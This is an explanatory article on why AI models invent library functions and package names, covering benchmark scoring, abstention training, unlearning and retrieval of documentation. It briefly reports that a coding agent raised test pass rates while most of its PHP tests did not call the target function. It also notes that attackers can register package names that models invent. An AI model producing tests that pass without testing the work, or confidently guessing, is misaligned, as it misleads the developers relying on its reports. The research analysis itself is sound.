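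The second premise is therefore plausible for Marcus's kind of world model but not for LeCun's. Marcus means a record of which entities exist. A system that had a complete record of pandas functions, and consulted it, would not write `read_yaml`. But this diagnosis amounts to saying that the model lacks a reliable list, which a developer can supply without inventing a new kind of AI. A world model in LeCun's sense predicts the results of actions. It could predict exactly what Python does when a function is missing and still lack the information that `read_yaml` is missing. Learning from video instead of text would not supply that fact, and the Is-It-Valid theorem doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

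### Would a real world model know its own gaps?

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that an expert who guesses `read_yaml` usually knows it is a guess and looks it up, whereas a language model often goes on to explain the function's parameters. On this view, a real world model includes knowledge of its own gaps, and the confident explanation shows that language models don't have one.

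The simplest way for a database to handle gaps is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the records as false. This works when the records are complete. The pandas reference lists all of the library's public readers, so a system that relies on it can safely conclude that `read_yaml` does not exist. The assumption is less safe in Marcus's example, because the Library of Congress does not hold every book. It fails badly for a model's patchy memory of npm, where a system needs to be able to answer "unknown" as well as "exists" and "does not exist".

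This reply identifies what is missing better than the original argument does, but it changes the claim. The original claim was that learning from text produces no model of the world. In the reply, the question is whether a language model can recognise the limits of what it has learned, which is a matter of degree. Claude 3.5 Haiku had internal features that distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4 Turbo could identify most of its own invented packages when asked. Both had some of this self-knowledge, but it was imperfect and didn't always affect the answer. A system with an excellent model of physical objects could have the same fault, because it could predict how a cup falls without knowing which cups it has never seen.

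### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about what would reduce invented functions. The first column of predictions is based on the strict version of the world-model argument, in which text can teach only form.

| Change | If models learn only form | If models lack particular facts | If models don't act on their own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, more text | Little improvement | Improvement for widely documented libraries, little for rare or new ones | Improvement only if the model also learns to express doubt |
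| Documentation in the input | Some correct copying, but no reliable conclusion that an unlisted function is missing | A large drop where the documentation covers the request | A drop where it covers the request, and continued guessing where it doesn't |
| Training on execution records | A large drop, if the records supply the missing model | Fewer ordinary bugs, but little change in invented names | Little change unless the training also rewards caution |
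| Error messages from running the code | Repeated guessing | Correction of most invented names that the run reaches | Correction after the error, but no fewer inventions in the first draft |

The evidence on scale favours the second explanation, that models lack particular facts, over the first, that they learn only form. Dasu and colleagues found that size helps much more with theoretical impossibilities than with plausible false names. A shortage of particular facts would produce that gap, whereas there is no obvious reason to expect it if models learned only form. Invented PyTorch functions also fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so the rate of invention is not fixed, though newer training methods may have contributed as much as size.

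The most informative test of documentation would be to request something the library doesn't have. Researchers could give a model the complete list of pandas readers, which includes none for YAML, and ask it to load a YAML file. If the model copied names from the list correctly but still wrote `read_yaml`, that would support the first explanation or the third. If it noticed that the list had no YAML reader and used PyYAML, the main problem would have been that it didn't know pandas lacked one.

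Training on execution records would most clearly separate the first two explanations. A record of a successful program shows what real functions do, which should help a model find bugs, but it contains no more evidence about whether `read_yaml` exists than the program's text does. Only a record of a failed call would show that the function is missing, and only for that function and version.

A language model that runs the code no longer has to predict the result. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on building explicit world models and declared that "the world is its own best model". Checking the physical world can take a robot a lot of time and resources, but for a question about pandas, the relevant part of the world is the installed library, which a program can inspect in a fraction of a second.

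## Can training stop models from guessing?

Training can make a model guess much less often, and current models differ widely in how often they guess. But most tests and many training rewards give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so guessing can only help the model's score. Targeted training has removed more than 80% of invented package names from some small models, though in one case the model then wrote much worse code. Training cannot teach a model about a function that developers add to a library afterwards.

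### Why a guess pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining, or saying "I don't know", also earns 0. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing is the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them has some chance of being right.

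If each error costs one point, the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstention is better. For a penalty L and a probability p of being right, the expected score of a guess is

p − L(1 − p)

A guess has an expected score above zero only if p, the probability that it is right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

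Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations. SWE-bench, in which models fix problems from real software projects, gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a wrong fix.

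Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the scoring matters. The last column subtracts one point for each error.

| Model | Right, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini also abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. When the instructions were to guess if unsure, with credit only for correct answers, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

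Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods. A change that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" will usually replace a few lucky guesses too, which lowers the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard.

### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rules. For example, a correct answer might earn one point and an error lose three, or equivalently, abstaining might earn 75% of the credit. The model can then guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

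To test the idea, the researchers used a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers asked whether different scoring systems would encourage a developer to adopt this check. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty of 1 |
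|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring but raised every score with open rubrics. In the middle column, where errors carry no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gains in that column come from having a second try and provide little evidence about abstention.

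The check still improved all four scores when the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust to it. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for errors, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Instructions alone evidently don't make a model cautious enough. The experiment changed only prompts, and no one has yet shown that models trained with open rubrics would guess less in ordinary use, where people rarely say how serious an error would be.

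### What pass-or-fail tests teach a coding model

Rewarding a coding model for programs that pass tests discourages some inventions. When the request is to load `staff.yaml`, a program that calls `pd.read_yaml` crashes and gets no reward, while one that uses PyYAML passes. With enough such examples, the model should learn to prefer PyYAML. This may partly explain why invented PyTorch functions became much rarer between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

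The reward doesn't help if the model can't produce a working alternative. Suppose the program needs a function from an obscure library, and the model's best candidate has a 30% chance of existing. Writing the call earns 0.3 on average if the rest of the program is correct. Replying that it needs to see the documentation earns 0, the same as a crash. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to write the call.

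Planted names are a harder case. If a user asks for a package that nobody has published, no program can satisfy the request, and the model should say so. Training only on solvable tasks never rewards that response. Developers could add impossible tasks and reward the model for pointing out the problem, but they would also need similar-looking solvable tasks, as in the experiment by Dasu and colleagues. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by rejecting every package it doesn't recognise.

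Partial answers are also hard to score. A model might write a complete program and warn that one function may not exist. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes (correct, incorrect and abstain) don't cover this kind of hedging. For code, the warning is useful if it names the doubtful call, since the developer can check that one line. A general reminder to verify the code is much less useful, and a model rewarded for it would soon add it to every answer.

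### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It asks factual questions in six domains, one of which is software engineering, and models can decline to answer. The results from October and November 2026 cover a wide range:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59 |
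| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4 |

These are not the shares of all answers that were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets six wrong and declines four, its hallucination rate is 60%, although only 6% of its responses are wrong. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the full answer.

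How much a model knows is largely separate from how readily it declines to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest hallucination rate in the table, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

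The benchmark's main score therefore adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each error subtracted less than about half a point, Claude Opus 5.5 would score higher, and if it subtracted more, Gemini 4 Carbon would. For a developer, an invented function that crashes at once may do little harm, but an invented package that someone has since registered could do serious harm.

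#### How quickly the rates have changed

Google's models used to guess far more often. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time but a hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% came within a year of Gemini 3 Pro's 88%.

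OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but the October edition of the benchmark had removed questions that had become too easy, so the newer model doesn't necessarily guess more.

These results are the best evidence that a high rate of guessing is not a fixed property of language models. They don't show which changes in training lowered the rates, or how much of the drop came from other changes to the models.

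Companies' own hallucination figures can differ greatly from outside measurements. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on launch day OpenAI changed its published figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sets of figures show Astra improving on Sol, but they clearly don't measure the same thing.

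None of these figures measures how often models invent functions. A model asked a factual question can say it doesn't know, but a model asked for a program is expected to write one. Gemini 4 Argon might decline to say which parameters an obscure function takes and still make some up when it has to call that function. To find out whether models that guess less also invent fewer functions, researchers could run tests such as Churilov's on models with very different rates of guessing.

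### Rewarding "I don't know"

The most direct remedy is to penalize errors during training. *TruthRL* (2025) presents a form of reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination. The model answers each question several times, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that question.

For example, suppose a model answers a difficult question eight times, with one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers.

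| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Compared with average | Three-way reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |

When training rewards only correct answers, it discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. Using three reward levels instead lets training favor abstaining over a wrong answer, but still favor a correct answer most. On four benchmarks of factual knowledge, *TruthRL* reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

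Abstention training probably works as well as it does because it can use signals such as the "unknown name" features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Where a model has no such signal, as seems to be the case for many well-formed package names, training can only make it more cautious about everything, because it can't learn to abstain selectively.

A fixed reward also sets a fixed level of caution. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model does best by guessing whenever it is more than 50% confident. That may suit a quick script, but few people would want a coding agent to install a package it thinks has a 55% chance of being real. A developer could set a higher penalty, but the model would then refuse more often to use packages that exist. Another option is to train with several stated penalties, so that the model learns to be more cautious when the penalty is higher.

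### Training invented packages out of a model

Package names allow a more specific approach, because a program can look up whether a name is real. Spracklen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small open models on examples that contained only valid package names. The share of invented names fell from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama 7B and from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek 6.7B. DeepSeek's new rate was lower than that of any GPT model in the study.

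Fine-tuning also made the models worse at writing code. DeepSeek's score on a standard programming test fell by 26.1%, and CodeLlama's fell by 3.1%. A developer using the fine-tuned DeepSeek model would have seen fewer invented packages but many more programs that didn't work. Fine-tuning changes numbers that the model uses for all its output, so training on a narrow task can easily damage other abilities.

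#### Adaptive unlearning

The newer method in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this damage by treating each token according to its role. The method, called adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved list of the packages on PyPI.
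3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones and keeps all other tokens close to what the model would have written anyway.
4. The model rewords prompts that no longer produce inventions, or that it has already trained on for five rounds, and the process starts again.

Lowering the probability of a name sounds simple, but it can ruin a model. The obvious method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and pushes the probability down without limit, which can drag related abilities down with it. Adaptive unlearning uses a loss that levels off. If r is the new probability of an invented name divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a constant that controls the strength, the loss for that name is

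log(1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, which leaves little to gain from lowering r further.

An early version of the training ignored every token outside the package names. This made the model much worse at coding, and it sometimes kept producing tokens without stopping.

The table compares adaptive unlearning with gradient ascent on two DeepSeek models. The coding score is an average over four sets of programming problems.

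| Model and method | Invented names, % | Coding score, % |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 21.2 | 67.0 |
| 7B, gradient ascent | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| 7B, adaptive unlearning | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| 16B, original | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| 16B, gradient ascent | 13.8 | 77.4 |
| 16B, adaptive unlearning | 6.1 | 73.2 |

On the smaller model, adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the inventions and the coding score rose slightly. On the larger one, it removed 78%, but the coding score fell by about four points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invention with almost no drop in coding score, so a developer who cared most about working code might prefer it. Spracklen and colleagues suspect that the larger model did worse with adaptive unlearning because it uses only about 2.4 of its 16 billion parameters for each token, which spreads the training signal thinly, but they did not test this.

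Training had to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely. On the 7B model, doing only one of these left about 12% of names invented. A model that learns to avoid one invented name may produce another if it hasn't learned which real name to use instead.

#### How far the improvement reaches

The 88% figure comes from a narrow test. The researchers chose 20 prompts that produced many inventions and trained on those. The 40 test prompts were new, but ChatGPT had written them as variants of the same 20 tasks. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when tasks are reworded, but not that it carries over to tasks that need different packages, which is what a developer would care about most.

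Six rounds of rewording the prompts during training did lower the rate on the test prompts substantially, to 3.9%, compared with 12.7% when the model trained only on the original wording. Simpler fixes may therefore fall short, because a model can learn to avoid an invented name in response to one prompt and still produce it in response to a similar one.

The changes were also less isolated than the paper claims. It uses KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions, to measure how far the model's output moved from the original. On the 7B model, the paper emphasises the contrast between a divergence of 0.08 for ordinary code and 1.42 for questions about packages. But the divergence for general instructions was 0.99, so the model's responses to those changed substantially too, and the coding tests were not designed to show how.

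The labels are also limited because the method checks only whether a name is in the registry, not whether the package suits the task. After training, the model answered one prompt about web frameworks with `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` instead of two invented names, but `wsgiref` comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed. The method would even reinforce an invented name if an attacker had registered it before the list was saved.

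### Teaching a model new libraries

Developers can teach a model the true names instead of teaching it to avoid false ones. An influential earlier result suggested that this could make the model less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

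One explanation is that training a model to state facts it has no basis for also teaches it to guess when it answers other questions. The experiment gives a reason to check for this side effect in code, but it does not prove that the effect occurs there, because it used an older model and trivia questions.

*CodeSync* (2025) tested whether training could bring models up to date with changed libraries. It collected updates to 220 functions and other interface elements in six Python libraries and built 2,200 training examples from them. Models still had trouble with the updated interfaces after several kinds of preference training, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

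#### Learning from tested examples

A more successful attempt gave models much more practice. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to use two Python libraries largely unfamiliar to them, `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda`. Both libraries first appeared in June 2024 and served as stand-ins for a company's private code, for which few examples exist.

Another language model can write the training examples, but it may also invent functions. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation of `ndonnx` and asked for 200 tasks with solutions, 46% of the results had obvious runtime errors, often because they called functions that don't exist. Most of the tasks were also too simple, with 74% using fewer than four of the library's functions.

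Zhang and colleagues therefore built up the examples in stages and ran each one. A model first received the descriptions of one to five functions and wrote a small task with a solution. It then combined two or three earlier examples into a harder one. A program discarded any solution that was not valid Python or failed its tests, and a language model judge removed unrealistic tasks. Each of the three models produced its own training set this way, with 20,000 examples for `ndonnx` and 6,000 for `numba-cuda`.

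| Average of three models | `ndonnx`, before → after | `numba-cuda`, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls that don't exist, % | 26.3 → 4.3 | 8.3 → 3.2 |
| Required functions that the code used, % | 21.1 → 62.2 | 26.1 → 55.7 |

The second row is important because a model could reduce its invented calls simply by avoiding the library. These models used the library more, invented less and solved more tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for instance, solved 48.0% of the `ndonnx` tasks at the first attempt, up from 23.4%.

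The training moderately reduced general coding performance. On two sets of ordinary programming problems, the change in first-attempt success rate ranged from a gain of 0.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.4, with an average loss of about 2.3. But those problems mostly need only Python's built-in functions, so they are a poor test of whether training on `ndonnx` had made a model more likely to invent functions in pandas. Gekhman and colleagues found this kind of side effect with trivia.

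Each library also needed its own fine-tuned version of each model. This is feasible for a company with one important internal library, but not for the hundreds of thousands of packages on PyPI. Every new release of a library would also make some of the examples out of date.

### What happens after training ends

Training can't teach a model about changes that developers have not yet made. A model that finished training in the summer of 2026 would not know about `DataFrame.select`, which pandas added that October, even if it had learned every earlier pandas function perfectly. It also would not know about the functions in a company's private code unless the company trained it on them.

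A model that has learned to reject unfamiliar names makes the opposite error in such cases. If a user asks for a program that uses `DataFrame.select`, the model might reply that pandas has no such method, which was true in September but no longer is.

Abstention training should therefore teach models to give a more precise answer than "that does not exist". A model can have enough information to answer that a method was missing from the versions in its training data, that pandas changes several times a year, and that the user may have a newer release. It could then check the installed version or ask the user to. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that reply, although it is the most accurate one available to a model that can't look the method up.

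## Does giving the model documentation help?

Documentation usually helps, but the gain depends on what the model learned in training and which pages it receives. The largest measured gains are for public libraries that rarely appear in training data. If a library has changed since training, documentation makes the model more likely to use the new version, though it may still use the old one. With private libraries, models often misuse functions even when they have the right page.

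### How retrieval works

Retrieval means fetching documentation or code and placing it in the model's input before it answers. The model stays the same, so when a library changes, a developer only has to replace the old documentation or code.

Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, gave models access to the documentation of `docplex.cp`, IBM's Python library for describing scheduling problems to a solver. One request was to schedule a shift at a bottling plant where the filling machine needs cleaning between flavours. On a problem of this type, an agent went through four steps:

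1. **Form a query.** The agent broke the problem down into nine concepts and searched for all of them at once.
2. **Fetch pages.** From the search results, it chose 15 names and requested their full entries. Three lookups failed. In two cases the agent had looked in the wrong module, which it then corrected. The third name was in a module that the collection didn't include.
3. **Place them in the input.** The model received the entries, along with two complete example programs that resembled the task.
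4. **Generate.** After six calls to the documentation tools, the agent wrote the program.

Simpler systems search once, score each page by its similarity to the query, and keep the k pages with the highest scores. BM25, a common scoring method, counts the words that the query and the page share and gives more weight to rare words. Other methods convert the query and the page into lists of numbers and compare those, so they can match different words with similar meanings.

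A ranked search returns k pages even if none is relevant. If a model searched the pandas documentation for a way to load a YAML file, the top result might be `read_json`, and the model would not learn from that page that pandas has no YAML reader. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues therefore added a tool that looks up exact names and returns either the complete entry or a message that the name is missing.

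Retrieval can fail at any of the four steps:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Form a query | The model doesn't search because it has no doubts, or it searches for a name it has invented |
| Fetch pages | The right page is missing, ranks too low or describes another version |
| Place them in the input | Irrelevant pages mislead the model, and long ones add cost |
| Generate | The model keeps to what it learned in training, misuses a function or invents what the pages don't cover |

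### Rare public functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether documentation helps models call rare functions. Its benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The researchers counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They treated a call as valid if its arguments fitted the definition of the required function.

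All the models tested are now out of date, but rarity had a clear effect. GPT-4o's calls were valid for 93.66% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times and only 38.58% of those that appeared at most ten times.

The researchers then added documentation, using a search tool whose accuracy they could set. In the main test, the tool returned one page per task, which was the right page half the time.

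| GPT-4o, valid calls, % | Common functions (over 100 uses) | Less common (11 to 100) | Rare (0 to 10) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| One page every time | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| One page only when needed | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

Fetching a documentation page every time raised scores on rare functions by about nine percentage points but lowered scores on common functions by 39.02 points. Overall, GPT-4o did better with no documentation.

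#### Why a wrong page does so much harm

If GPT-4o's score on common functions stayed at about 94% with the right page, it must have fallen to about 16% with the wrong page to produce the average of 54.63%. So the wrong page usually led the model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given the right one.

The wording of the prompt probably contributed. In the researchers' example, the prompt says to use "the following API information as reference" and then gives the page. A model that follows this instruction will try to call the function on the page, even if the task needs another one. If there are several pages, the model has to choose between them. Results for a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, fit this explanation. Its score on common functions fell sharply with one page but partly recovered with two or more, although the chance that the right page was among them was still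 50%.

Documentation harmed StarCoder2-3B's use of common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant pages.

#### Fetching a page only when needed

The last row of the table shows the researchers' remedy, which is to let the model write a draft first. A program then applies two checks to the function name in the draft:

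- Is the name in an index of all the functions in the two cloud services?
- Did the model give every token of the name a probability of at least 0.8?

If either answer is no, the program fetches a page and the model tries again. With GPT-4o, the program did this for 3.41% of common functions and 50.56% of rare ones, and the model's average score was 8.20 points higher than without documentation. Even on rare functions, this method did better than fetching a page every time, probably because GPT-4o already knew over a third of them and a wrong page could cause it to get those wrong.

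The two checks catch different mistakes. The index check catches invented names, but not a real function that does the wrong job. With the index check alone, StarCoder2-3B made valid calls to 35.96% of rare functions, compared with 46.07% when it received a documentation page every time. The probability check can catch some of the remaining errors, but not a wrong name the model is confident about. With both checks, almost 45% of GPT-4o's calls to rare functions were still invalid.

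#### What a useful page contains

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of a page matter, this time always giving StarCoder2-3B the right page. Without documentation, 41.80% of its calls were valid. A description of the function raised this to 53.22%, and a list of its required and optional arguments raised it to 86.82%. The full page was only slightly better, at 88.75%, and took about 13 times as many tokens as the list.

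Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, found instead that code examples helped most. They tested four models from 2024 on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries, including Polars and GeoPandas, which handle tables of data. Documentation improved the models' performance by 83% to 220%.

Those gains are an upper limit, because the researchers made each task by deleting a line from an example in the documentation, and in the main experiments they gave the model the page with the complete example still on it. The model could often copy the answer, which also helps explain why examples helped more than lists of arguments. Chen and colleagues ran the code and compared its output with the expected result, whereas Jain and colleagues checked only whether the arguments fitted, and a list of arguments is enough to get that right.

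Chen and colleagues warn that an example can mislead a model if it doesn't cover the intended use. Models could sometimes overcome small errors in a documentation page, such as a parameter that doesn't exist, by relying on the rest of the page or on what they had learned in training.

### Libraries that change

Models learn from text about many versions of a library, often without a label showing which version the text describes. Cipollone and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. The gap was widest for the most recent releases, but the dates when the models' training data ended did not explain it.

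When the researchers added the required version number to the prompt, models changed some of their answers but were no more accurate. A version number helps only if the model has learned what each version contained.

A description of the required function with its name removed did help, by 10 to 20 points. The description mainly specified what the missing line of code should do, which a developer would normally explain in the request. Cipollone and colleagues take the result as evidence that documentation helps, but it is weaker evidence about retrieval, where the page also supplies the name and parameters.

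*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval more directly, with 328 problems that each require a particular version of a Python library. In one problem, the plotting library seaborn has replaced the parameter `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, but GPT-4o-mini still used `bw`. Documentation raised the share of problems solved from 48.5% to 58.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 50.0% to 56.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no model reached 60%.

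The search probably caused some of the remaining failures. It returned three pages per problem, about 42% of them relevant, and found only about half of all the relevant pages. The models improved despite the irrelevant pages, which suggests that irrelevant pages are less harmful than the CloudAPIBench results imply, at least when a model receives several pages and the task is hard to solve from memory.

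#### Changes after training

The libraries in *GitChameleon 2.0* date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen the relevant versions in training. When a function changes after training, the documentation contradicts what the model remembers. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that in this situation documentation made models much more likely to adopt the updated function, but the resulting programs often failed to run. Some models left out the new function or kept using the old one. More than half of the runtime failures came from incorrect use of the library, including wrong parameters and invented behaviour. Asking the model to reflect on its answer helped.

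Documentation can also help models avoid deprecated functions that still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs twice, once accepting such functions and once rejecting them. With retrieval, the two scores differed by 3.66 points, the smallest gap among the methods compared, although the overall improvement was moderate.

A documentation search has to use the pages for the installed version of a package, which may not be the latest. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which projects list the packages they need, and many of the projects used versions well behind the latest release. A model working on a project with pandas 3.0 could read the current reference and write a call to `DataFrame.select`, which fails in versions before 3.1. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of eight libraries in which version-specific documentation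 improved code completion.

### Private libraries

The measured gains from documentation are modest, though it might be expected to help most with a company's private code, which a model has usually never seen. Zhang and colleagues, whose training method for unfamiliar libraries appears in the previous section, also gave models exactly the documentation each task needed, so that no search could fail. On tasks for `numba-cuda`, the first-attempt success rate of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 35.88% to 44.22%, and that of DeepSeek-V3 rose from 29.95% to 39.04%.

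Most of the remaining errors came from misuse of the functions in the documentation. For example, a model might misread the description of a function's parameters and call the function incorrectly. *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports the same problem with private libraries, along with calls to functions that the documentation doesn't contain. It argues that a model that only reads the documentation starts each task as if it had never used the library before. It proposes recording which programs worked and which failed, and using that record in later tasks.

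On CloudAPIBench, the right documentation page more than doubled StarCoder2-3B's score. The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result may have more to do with the tasks than with whether a library is private. CloudAPIBench tests a single call and its arguments, while Zhang and colleagues required working programs. A page can supply a function's name and parameters, but a program also needs several functions to work together. The libraries Zhang and colleagues tested were also public stand-ins for private code.

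### Code from the same project

Much of what a program calls is defined in the project itself, so the project's source code can serve as documentation. In *XREPOTEST*, models wrote tests for functions in real projects. In the standard setting, a model saw only the function and the outline of its class. In another, it also saw the whole file containing the function.

| Language | Tests that failed through an invented API, %: standard → whole file | Tests that passed, %: standard → whole file |
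|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.05 → 36.09 | 6.98 → 10.74 |
| Go | 18.89 → 14.35 | 22.51 → 31.59 |
| Ruby | 42.17 → 41.88 | 8.69 → 14.01 |
| Julia | 47.90 → 50.10 | 13.59 → 16.91 |
| PHP | 35.55 → 40.61 | 12.39 → 19.56 |

More tests passed in every language, but inventions fell clearly only in Rust and Go. In PHP they rose by about five percentage points. The paper suggests that the additional code gave models more opportunities to misuse the project's framework. The rise may also partly reflect how the paper counts failures, because it records only one cause for each failed test. Syntax and compilation failures in PHP fell from 17.23% to 12.07%, so some tests that previously stopped there may have run far enough to reach an invented call.

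The same file could help one model and harm another. In Ruby, it raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 6.37% to 16.30% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 25.78% to 13.04%. Searching the project for relevant code helped Claude 4.5 Sonnet in Go and PHP but made it slightly worse in Julia.

Claude Code, an agent that could explore the project and run its own tests, did much better. On a smaller set of functions, it raised the pass rate from 42.6% to 98.4% in Go and from 38.5% to 72.3% in Rust. But the pass rate doesn't show whether a test calls the function it is supposed to test. In PHP, only 27.6% of the agent's tests did so directly, compared with 98.9% without the agent.

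### Do coding agents look things up?

Most current coding agents can search the web or read the documentation on a developer's computer, but don't always do it. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model has no reason to check a function if it doesn't know the function has changed. And if the old call still runs, no error message will prompt a search.

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested two ways of supplying documentation for features new in version 16. One was a "skill", a set of instructions and reference material that an agent can open when needed. The other was a short index of the documentation, placed in AGENTS.md, a file that agents read at the start of their work. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that agents with the index passed every test. Agents with the skill did no better than agents without documentation unless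 they were explicitly told to use the skill, and even then they passed at most 79%. The Next.js team attributes the difference to agents often failing to recognise when they should search.

Next.js' newer *AI Agent Evaluations*, from March 2026, covers several agents on 21 tasks. The AGENTS.md file raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 71% to 100% and that of GPT 5.4 from 86% to 95%.

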